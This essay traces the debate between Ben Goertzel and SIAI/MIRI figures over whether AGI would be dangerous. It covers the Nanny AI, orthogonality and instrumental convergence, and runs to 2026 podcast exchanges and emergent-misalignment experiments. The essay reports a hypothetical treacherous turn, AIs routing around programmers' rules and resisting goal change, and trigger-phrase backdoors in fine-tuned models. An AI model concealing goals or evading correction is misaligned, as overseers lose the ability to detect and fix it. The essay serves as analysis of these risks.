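He had described the Nanny in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be an AGI perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would keep dangerous technologies in check while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its other goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would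 oppose if they knew about it.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people will be less and less able to prevent this. He also assumed that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good Singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted this and, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel complained in the dialogue that they had not explained why, since a Nanny would not need to rewrite itself radically. Muehlhauser replied that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves because doing so helps them achieve their goals.

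A Nanny that obeyed its inhibitions would avoid the problem of keeping goals stable through a million rewrites. Its builders would still have to choose the right goals, and they would be giving those goals to a machine with nearly the absolute power that Yudkowsky had told designers to assume. Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the goals precisely. He proposed that the Nanny should stay open to the suggestion that it had misinterpreted them, but conceded that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He argued that the plan was better than the alternatives, but did not claim that it was safe.

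### Mickey Mouse and the orthogonality thesis

The longest dispute in the dialogue was about whether a very intelligent machine could have a silly goal. In his practical work, Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By that definition, a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could be extremely intelligent. Yet he felt the goal was stupid, and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

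Muehlhauser did not know what that meant. He said the goal is stupid by human standards, but the machine would not be using human standards. He dropped the word "stupid" and asked whether such a machine would decide to change its goal. Following Omohundro, he thought it unlikely. As in the story of Gandhi and the pill, the machine would judge the change by its current goal, and giving up that goal would mean fewer Mickey Mouses.

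Goertzel's intuition was that nobody could build such a machine. He thought that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would probably depend partly on implicit processes that interact with the world, and these might move it away from some goals and toward others. He roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals in light of experience. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument, and added that SIAI, which paid people to think about these questions, had none either.

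His definition covers only machines that are free to revise their top-level goals, and his own Nanny would not be free to do so. When critics asked in 2011 why the Nanny would keep its goals, he wrote that an AI whose architecture inclines it toward certain goals is not automatically inclined to change them. If so, a machine with the Nanny's architecture and a foolish goal should keep that goal too. Goertzel might say that foolish goals are less stable than sensible ones, but he did not explain why. Drift is also not necessarily good, since a mind that can drift away from a Mickey Mouse goal might also drift away from kindness.

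In April Muehlhauser turned to Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which set out the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis could therefore hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a brilliant planner might lack whatever it takes to understand them.

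Goertzel granted that this might be true and asked who cared about possibility "in principle". He proposed an Interdependency Thesis instead: "Intelligence and final goals are in practice highly and subtly interdependent." At each level of intelligence, some goals would be much more probable than others.

The two theses are compatible, just as a person can have almost any combination of height and weight even though taller people tend to be heavier. Bostrom noted that he was claiming only logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might not be easy in practice. But the Interdependency Thesis supports Goertzel's case only if greater intelligence tends to go with goals that are good for people, and he did not show that it does. Bostrom, by contrast, thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of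 pi than one that values human welfare.

Goertzel said that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He expected that a superintelligence with the goal of calculating pi would soon pursue something less idiotic, because calculating pi doesn't need a superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter answered that people already devote themselves to pi, proving theorems about it, inventing algorithms and building supercomputers to calculate it. This shows that pi can keep a clever mind busy, but not that a mind would keep it as its only final goal. Another commenter, who came closer to supporting Goertzel, argued that it is very hard to give a machine a goal about the world itself, because the machine knows the world only through its sensors. A machine meant to maximise paperclips might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and look at the reflections. However, the same difficulty would apply to giving a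 machine the goal of looking after people.

One reader of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* called the orthogonality thesis "both stronger and weaker than we need". The reader thought it was enough to say that nobody knew which goals were compatible with very great power, so nobody had reason to expect good ones. This is a sound reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings kindness, but it doesn't support the Scary Idea, because the same ignorance gives no reason to expect bad goals either. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, went further than Bostrom and argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible, but this doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one.

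### From useful means to likely behaviour

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. A machine calculating pi and a machine counting grains of sand will both get further if they survive, keep their goals, become smarter and acquire more hardware. Even a small goal might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. Bostrom imagined one that has made the 32 paperclips it was built to make, and then keeps acquiring resources to recheck the count, because it has no other use for them.

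Bostrom wrote that such means are useful for "a wide range" of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Goertzel accepted that they are useful but not that agents would pursue them. He thought this step assumed something like natural selection, in which agents that fail to gather resources die out, and he had read Omohundro the same way. Muehlhauser said the argument had never required competition, because intelligent systems make plans and pursue whatever helps them reach their goals. He added that if programmers wrote rules to prevent this, a superhuman AGI would recognize the rules as obstacles and look for a way around them.

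Muehlhauser was right about competition. Selection could explain why unthinking creatures act as if they want resources, but an agent that can plan may work out for itself that resources are useful.

Goertzel's point about the words "wide range" was stronger, because a range can be wide and still leave out the goals that people actually give their machines. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, the conclusion would follow more easily, but Goertzel would have rejected the premise. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom wrote that some objectives are useful for "almost any" final goal, which is close to the version Goertzel rejected. Bostrom also listed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, and one with equally powerful competitors might not find expansion worthwhile. Nathaniel Sharadin has since argued, in *Promotionalism,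 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

One can apply the argument without surveying all possible goals by asking whether power would help a particular machine that someone proposes to build. Power would plainly help the Nanny. Goertzel's design even includes a mandate to prevent technologies that threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals. So at least one AGI that he wanted people to consider building would hold on to power, and the outcome would depend on whether its goals were right.

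Muehlhauser thought an AGI's goals would almost certainly be wrong, because what humans want is complex and fragile, and humans themselves are confused about it. A superhuman AGI would then optimise the world for something else. Goertzel doubted that "optimising" was a useful description of a superhuman mind. He compared it to a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is partly accurate but misses most of what humans do. His comparison is a fair warning against confident predictions, but it also applies to his own. If human concepts cannot capture how such a mind works, nobody can be confident that a good upbringing will make it benevolent.

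### Sotala's draft

On 31 March 2012, between the two parts of the dialogue, Kaj Sotala posted a draft called *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. He quoted Goertzel's reply about random minds and called it a valid complaint. He then tried to show that an AGI built and raised just as Goertzel proposed would still have a very large chance of being unfriendly. His eight premises, slightly compressed, were:

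1. People will eventually lose control of the AGI's goals and behaviour.
2. It does not matter whether the AGI understands what people wanted unless that understanding guides its actions in the right way.
3. Giving it that kind of understanding requires some way of defining people's intentions.
4. It also requires defining the concepts that make up those intentions.
5. The AGI may exploit any difference between its concepts and human ones, probably with catastrophic results.
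6. Common-sense concepts are complicated, and most have no fully satisfactory definition.
7. Without human inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that lead people to generalise from examples in similar ways, an AGI would probably learn the concepts wrongly even if it seemed to have learned them.
8. Its concepts would probably be too opaque for people to verify.

Sotala suggested that an AGI with a different concept of time might end up destroying humanity, even if it was right about nearly everything else.

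This was a better argument than the one about random minds, because it addressed what Goertzel planned to do. It also didn't require a hard takeoff, since people could lose control slowly. Its most doubtful premise is the one about exploiting differences. People's concepts differ too, yet people mostly manage to live together. A slight difference becomes catastrophic only if the AGI relentlessly pursues its own version of a concept and nobody can stop it. Goertzel's talk of drifting goals and implicit processes was a reason to doubt that a real AGI would be so relentless, though he also wanted his AGI to be more consistently goal-directed than people are.

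XiXiDu, whose posts had pressed SIAI for its evidence in 2010, asked why a superhuman AGI would misunderstand an instruction such as "Make people happy", when Google Maps can take people to McDonald's without any deep grasp of what they mean. Sotala answered that an AGI's programming is what the AGI is, rather than a set of instructions it interprets. He compared this to hunger, which people don't stop feeling when its evolutionary purpose no longer applies. He added that if he discovered he was a robot built to serve some scientist's goals, he would not want to adopt the scientist's values. XiXiDu replied that an AGI would have no such attachment to its existing values, because its most basic drive would be to act correctly. But someone would have to build in a drive to act correctly by human standards, which is the problem Sotala was describing. Sotala found XiXiDu's objection valuable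 enough to ask readers to vote it up, and said he needed to add his answer to the draft.

Another reader, writing as a theoretical computer scientist, thought the numbered premises made an informal discussion look rigorous, and wanted a definition of AGI at the start. A software developer returned to the point about random minds, arguing that random code nearly always crashes or gets stuck in a loop, so any mind that works and can improve itself is already far from random. The simplest such mind, the developer added, might just as plausibly protect all life. The developer called this last idea baseless speculation, but thought the Scary Idea was no better. A third reader suspected that Sotala had missed Goertzel's main disagreement, which was about values. Goertzel had once proposed "Growth, Choice, and Joy" as a sufficient basis for a friendly AI, and someone who thinks three broad principles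 are enough will worry less about small errors in an AGI's concepts.

Sotala changed the document's title after a reader questioned the term "Scary Idea" and pointed out that he had formulated the argument rather than formalised it. The draft then stalled. He explained in the comments that SIAI had so far preferred to pay him for other work, and that he would return to it "eventually". Weeks earlier, Muehlhauser had written that he badly wanted to produce papers of this kind if he could find the time.

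### Intuition and the burden of proof

Muehlhauser ended his side of the dialogue on 1 May, saying that it had reached diminishing returns. Goertzel observed in his closing remarks that both sides' intuitions were much stronger than their arguments. SIAI's people, he said, were convinced that AGI would kill everyone, but could argue only that it plausibly might. He was convinced that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would be benevolent if people raised it properly, but he too could argue only that this was plausible.

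A LessWrong post of 10 May, *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, suggested that onlookers judge how reliable each side's intuitions were by asking where they came from, how many people shared them and how accurate the same people's earlier intuitions had been. Goertzel's record was not encouraging. He had run an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom, and believed when the bubble burst that it had been close to success. A critic of SIAI replied that its researchers did so little programming that their intuitions deserved even less trust. Neither record is much evidence of whether a carefully raised AGI would be kind, since nobody had raised one.

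Goertzel also argued that a rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, but that getting other people's work banned requires either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. He wrote that his intuitions were enough to attract people to OpenCog, while SIAI's would not be enough to halt it, though he acknowledged that Muehlhauser had not asked for a halt.

That is a fair description of how democratic societies usually treat new projects. It is less convincing as a rule for who should have to prove what, because it works best when failure mainly harms people who chose to take part, and both men agreed that AGI could harm everyone. Governments already make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. But drug companies can run trials first, and Goertzel wanted to do much the same with his artificial toddlers.

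## How the dispute was restated, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book-length case that Muehlhauser had looked forward to during the dialogue. It combined orthogonality and instrumental convergence with an account of how a project to build AI might go wrong. One danger is what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop pretending. SIAI had raised this danger in 2010. Another is perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves a stated goal in a way nobody wanted, as in Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example. In Bostrom's version, an AI told to make people smile without touching their facial muscles stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

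### Goertzel's review of Bostrom

Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a long paper of the same title. He thought nearly all the book's main ideas had already appeared in Yudkowsky's writing, and that Bostrom had given them the careful philosophical treatment that Chalmers gave the Singularity. In his view, Bostrom set out the Scary Idea more rigorously than anyone at SIAI or MIRI had, but his arguments were no stronger than theirs.

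Goertzel did agree with Bostrom that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving software is a likely route to it, and that people will find its course hard to predict. He also tended to agree that an AGI with human-friendly goals would probably end up pursuing different ones if it were free to modify itself. He agreed only partly that the new goals would have little to do with human values, and he doubted that the change in goals would end the human race.

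Goertzel thought Bostrom had shown only that people might build a powerful AGI indifferent to humans, not that they probably would. He pointed to the chapter title "Is the default outcome doom?" as evidence of slant. He took the chapter's answer to be "maybe", and noted that no chapter asked whether the default outcome was utopia. But he admitted that the book never says outright that AGIs built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. His complaint was therefore partly about tone, and a writer may dwell on a danger because it is terrible, even if it is not probable.

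In 2012 Goertzel had objected that instrumental convergence assumed competition between AIs. In 2015 he argued that competition would favour AIs unlike those Bostrom described. An AI that preserves its goals can build only successors that share them, while a rival without that constraint can build whatever works best, and so should win. Goertzel did not think such a contest very likely. If one happened, his argument would be a reason to doubt that AIs preserve their goals, but it would be little comfort to people, because the same competition would weaken an AI's kindness to humans.

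He saw no reason to expect a treacherous turn, and suggested experimenting on AIs below human level to find the conditions that produce one. He thought perverse instantiation was mainly a problem for AIs that maximise an explicit formula, and that an AI that absorbed its values from dealing with people might avoid it. Today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, generally understand what people mean by "make us smile". However, Sotala had pointed out in 2012 that an AI can understand what people want without being guided by it.

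### Proof as a danger

By the 2020s, safety proofs had prominent advocates outside MIRI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wrote that if no mathematical proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find the vulnerabilities and exploit them. Under their proposal, an AGI would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommended, and people could check the proof without understanding the AGI's mind or trusting it.

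*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought several such approaches together. Omohundro was again a co-author, as were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The systems the paper describes need a mathematical model of how the AI affects the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to check that the AI meets the specification within the model.

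On 21 May 2024 Goertzel responded with a post called *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. In 2010 he had argued that a proof was probably infeasible, in which case looking for one might only waste time. The new title expresses a different criticism, that the concept itself could do harm even if nobody ever finds a proof, for example if governments banned every project that lacked one. In a 2025 essay he expressed a related fear, that alarm about AGI will lead to regulation that hands control to a small elite.

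In 2026 Goertzel still doubted that proof was feasible, but for a different reason. He said that language models were already fairly good at working with theorem-proving software, and that the bottleneck was describing the human world precisely enough to prove anything about an AI's effect on it. This objection is stronger than his old one about aliens and future physics, because it applies directly to the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues require, and better theorem provers will not remove it.

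### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas).

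Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim differs from the Scary Idea of 2010 in both its condition and its conclusion. Goertzel described the Scary Idea as the view that AGI built without a provably safe design, or something close to one, would be highly likely to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention proof in their claim, and they say flatly that everyone will die. Someone could therefore accept their claim while thinking that a much better science of AI, still well short of proof, would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Showing that proof is impossible, as Goertzel tried to do in 2010, does not refute them.

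Goertzel wrote that the book treats beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader of his essay pointed out that the book's claim covers only methods like today's. It is unclear whether the claim covers Goertzel's own work. He says that his Hyperon system, the successor to OpenCog, is very different from a language model, but his team's newest agent includes one. Even a wholly new design would fall outside the claim only if it rested on a much better understanding of AI.

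The complaint about how the case was argued continued after the book came out. Ethics Unwrapped, whose writers say they are not AI experts, found the book's arguments hard to assess because they often rely on parables, fairy tales and science fiction.

### Mind children, mammals and many owners

Goertzel published his reply to the book on 1 October 2025 and said it had "largely the same upshot" as his 2010 essay. He again dismissed the argument about random minds, writing that people will build "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This answers what Salamon told Goertzel's students in 2010, but the book's central claim is about the machines people would build with current methods, not random minds. To answer that claim, Goertzel needed to show that those methods, or his own, reliably produce the values their users intend.

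More broadly, he objected that Yudkowsky treats intelligence as pure optimisation. Goertzel sees minds as self-organising systems that try both to survive and to grow into something new. He thought it possible but unlikely that a superintelligence would understand the universe deeply and broadly yet be pig-headed about its goals.

In support, he pointed out that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more affectionate, and that humans extend compassion to more kinds of creature than most other mammals do. But mammals feed and raise their young, so they evolved affection for reasons unrelated to general intelligence. A machine would not have that evolutionary history. Humans are also a worrying example, because despite their compassion they kill billions of less intelligent animals for food every year.

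Goertzel also argued that AGI would be safer if thousands or millions of people developed and governed it, because the AGI would be less likely to have one group's narrow goals. He compared this to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison works well for accidental faults but less well for deliberate misuse. In 2015 he had acknowledged that people with bad aims could take open-source AGI code and privately turn it into killer robots or an evil superintelligence. But he thought the alternative was worse, because fear might push development underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous people.

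### The debate with Liron Shapira

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, debated Goertzel in the episode *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, which Play Podcasts dates to 19 May 2026. Shapira began by separating whether a superintelligence could kill everyone from whether it would. They agreed that it could. Goertzel thought that even an AI less intelligent than people could do it if someone connected buggy code to a powerful country's weapons.

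Both expected human-level AGI in about 2029 and a fast takeoff after it. In 2010 Goertzel had not known how to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff. He now expected the first human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six months to a year, and "way superhuman" within another year or two. He thought it could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient just by rewriting its own software, and that this might take as little as a week if the AGI were not cautious about altering itself.

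Goertzel had thus accepted much of the hard-takeoff premise. This makes his plan to learn from early systems harder to carry out, because researchers would have at most a year to study human-level AGI before it surpassed them. They would have to learn most of what they needed from weaker systems.

When Shapira asked him to estimate the chance of doom, Goertzel said that nobody had a rational way to calculate it. If he had to pick a number, he would say π per cent, because pi is a very nice number. He also said he could not tell whether the chance of other technologies destroying the world was 20 or 80 per cent. Shapira pointed out that a risky AI may be worth the gamble if people will probably destroy themselves anyway, but that they should be more careful if they will probably survive the century without it.

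Goertzel nevertheless said that he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, because he thought his own group would reach AGI first. He also argued that the right sort of AGI would reduce the risk of extinction. But he could not show that it would reduce the total risk without the comparison he had just declined to make. His uncertainty is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of doom, but it does not justify calling doom unlikely.

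#### Whether a superintelligence would become kind

Goertzel had hoped to show that a superintelligence would probably become compassionate even if it "starts off kind of nasty", but he told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself of this. He did have what he called a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a superintelligence that is already compassionate and has the right architecture will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. Roughly, it could simulate the effects of a change to its code before making it. In 2015, by contrast, he tended to agree that a self-modifying AGI would probably lose its human-friendly goals.

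Shapira took the admission about nasty superintelligences to mean that the orthogonality thesis was at least somewhat true. Goertzel called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading", though he thought it probably true in principle. Shapira then separated the claim that an extremely intelligent mind with terrible values is possible from the claims that such minds are common among possible minds and that people will build one. Goertzel thought the first claim probably true and was unsure about the second. Both said the third is the one that matters, which moved the argument from what minds could exist to what engineers can do.

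On that question Goertzel compared alignment to raising children, which he had found "not that hard" with his own three, now adults. Shapira objected that it was hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was built in, and said that an AGI would need a suitable motivational architecture before anyone could raise it well. This weakens the comparison, because parents don't have to design that part of a child. Goertzel compared the design work to a major engineering project such as building a bridge, and said that directing enough resources to it was a different kind of problem, one of politics and fundraising.

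Goertzel's mathematics worked for superintelligences with plentiful computing power, but he could not make it work for an AGI at about human level, which is much worse at predicting the effects of changing itself. He considered the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous.

Three days later, in his livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira agreed that goals tend to become stable as an AI grows more capable. He said they will probably settle on something unaligned, because nobody has the mathematics for the period before they stabilize. When his producer asked why that was more likely than the alternative, Shapira answered that nobody has the tools to steer an AI's goals to the right place, and that people may not always be able to stop an AI to correct it. These are good reasons to think that success is not assured, but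 they do not show that failure is probable unless good outcomes are also rare among those that unguided development would produce. Shapira thus did not justify the step from "could" to "probably would" that Goertzel had complained of in 2010.

Shapira also argued for what he called a Moore's law for goal achievement, by which machines will keep getting better at bringing about the outcomes they aim for. Since everyone lives on the same "game board", he argued, one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe and said that a superintelligence would not care about winning. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that was hardly the point of his life. The example shows that a stronger agent need not want to compete, but Goertzel already loves his daughter, and the dispute was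 about whether a superintelligence would care about people.

#### Goertzel's experiments

Shapira asked when Goertzel's own project would start giving up capability for the sake of alignment. Goertzel said it had not reached that point, but he described early failures. His team's agent, OmegaClaw, combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes breaks itself or badly misinterprets what its user wants. The team now has it test changes on a copy of itself first. They had not yet added the goal system meant to make it compassionate.

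Goertzel said nobody would solve the problem by theory alone, and that he had not wanted this to be true. OmegaClaw is a small version of the programme he proposed in 2010, and it has already shown one way self-modification goes wrong. But he said the agent was much less interesting when cut off from the internet, so the most informative experiments may be the hardest to contain.

He told Shapira that language models are poor at creativity and only recombine what people have fed them. In the same week, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes its claim about today's methods, and results like this make it less safe to assume that those methods will fall short of superintelligence.

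### Evidence from present systems

In his 2025 reply, Goertzel wrote that language models had already shown that intelligence and values are not orthogonal, and that people's success in shaping the models' behaviour suggests that machines can learn values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published the same year, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a small amount of training can change that behaviour widely. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

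On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. These included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o and a version trained on secure code almost never gave such answers. In another control, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the user requested it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

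Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on other narrow material, such as bad medical advice. Researchers at OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

The experiments support part of what Goertzel believes. A model's values are connected to the rest of it, since training it to write bad code also changed its output about humanity, and the repairs show that training can improve values as well as damage them. But the experiments do not count against orthogonality. A few thousand examples could make much the same model either mostly benign or often malicious, so its intelligence did not determine its values. The evidence would count against the thesis if researchers repeatedly tried and failed to make capable models malicious, or if models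 became more benign as they became more capable, whatever their training.

The findings also bear on how well people can give a system the values they intend. The harmful training data contained no instructions to enslave anyone, so developers who knew only that it was code might not have predicted the result. The findings don't establish what a superhuman system would do. Such a system might understand its training well enough to resist it, or to give the expected answers while keeping other goals, and a questionnaire might not reveal the difference.

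The same research gives some support to Goertzel's hope that people can learn from early systems. Betley and colleagues found an unexpected fault in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the researchers at OpenAI found a way to fix it.

But such faults can stay hidden. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but only when they contained the phrase, so testers who did not know it would have missed the problem. The researchers planted this trigger, whereas a treacherous turn would need an AI that works out for itself when concealment would succeed. A superhuman AI would be much better at that than GPT-4o.
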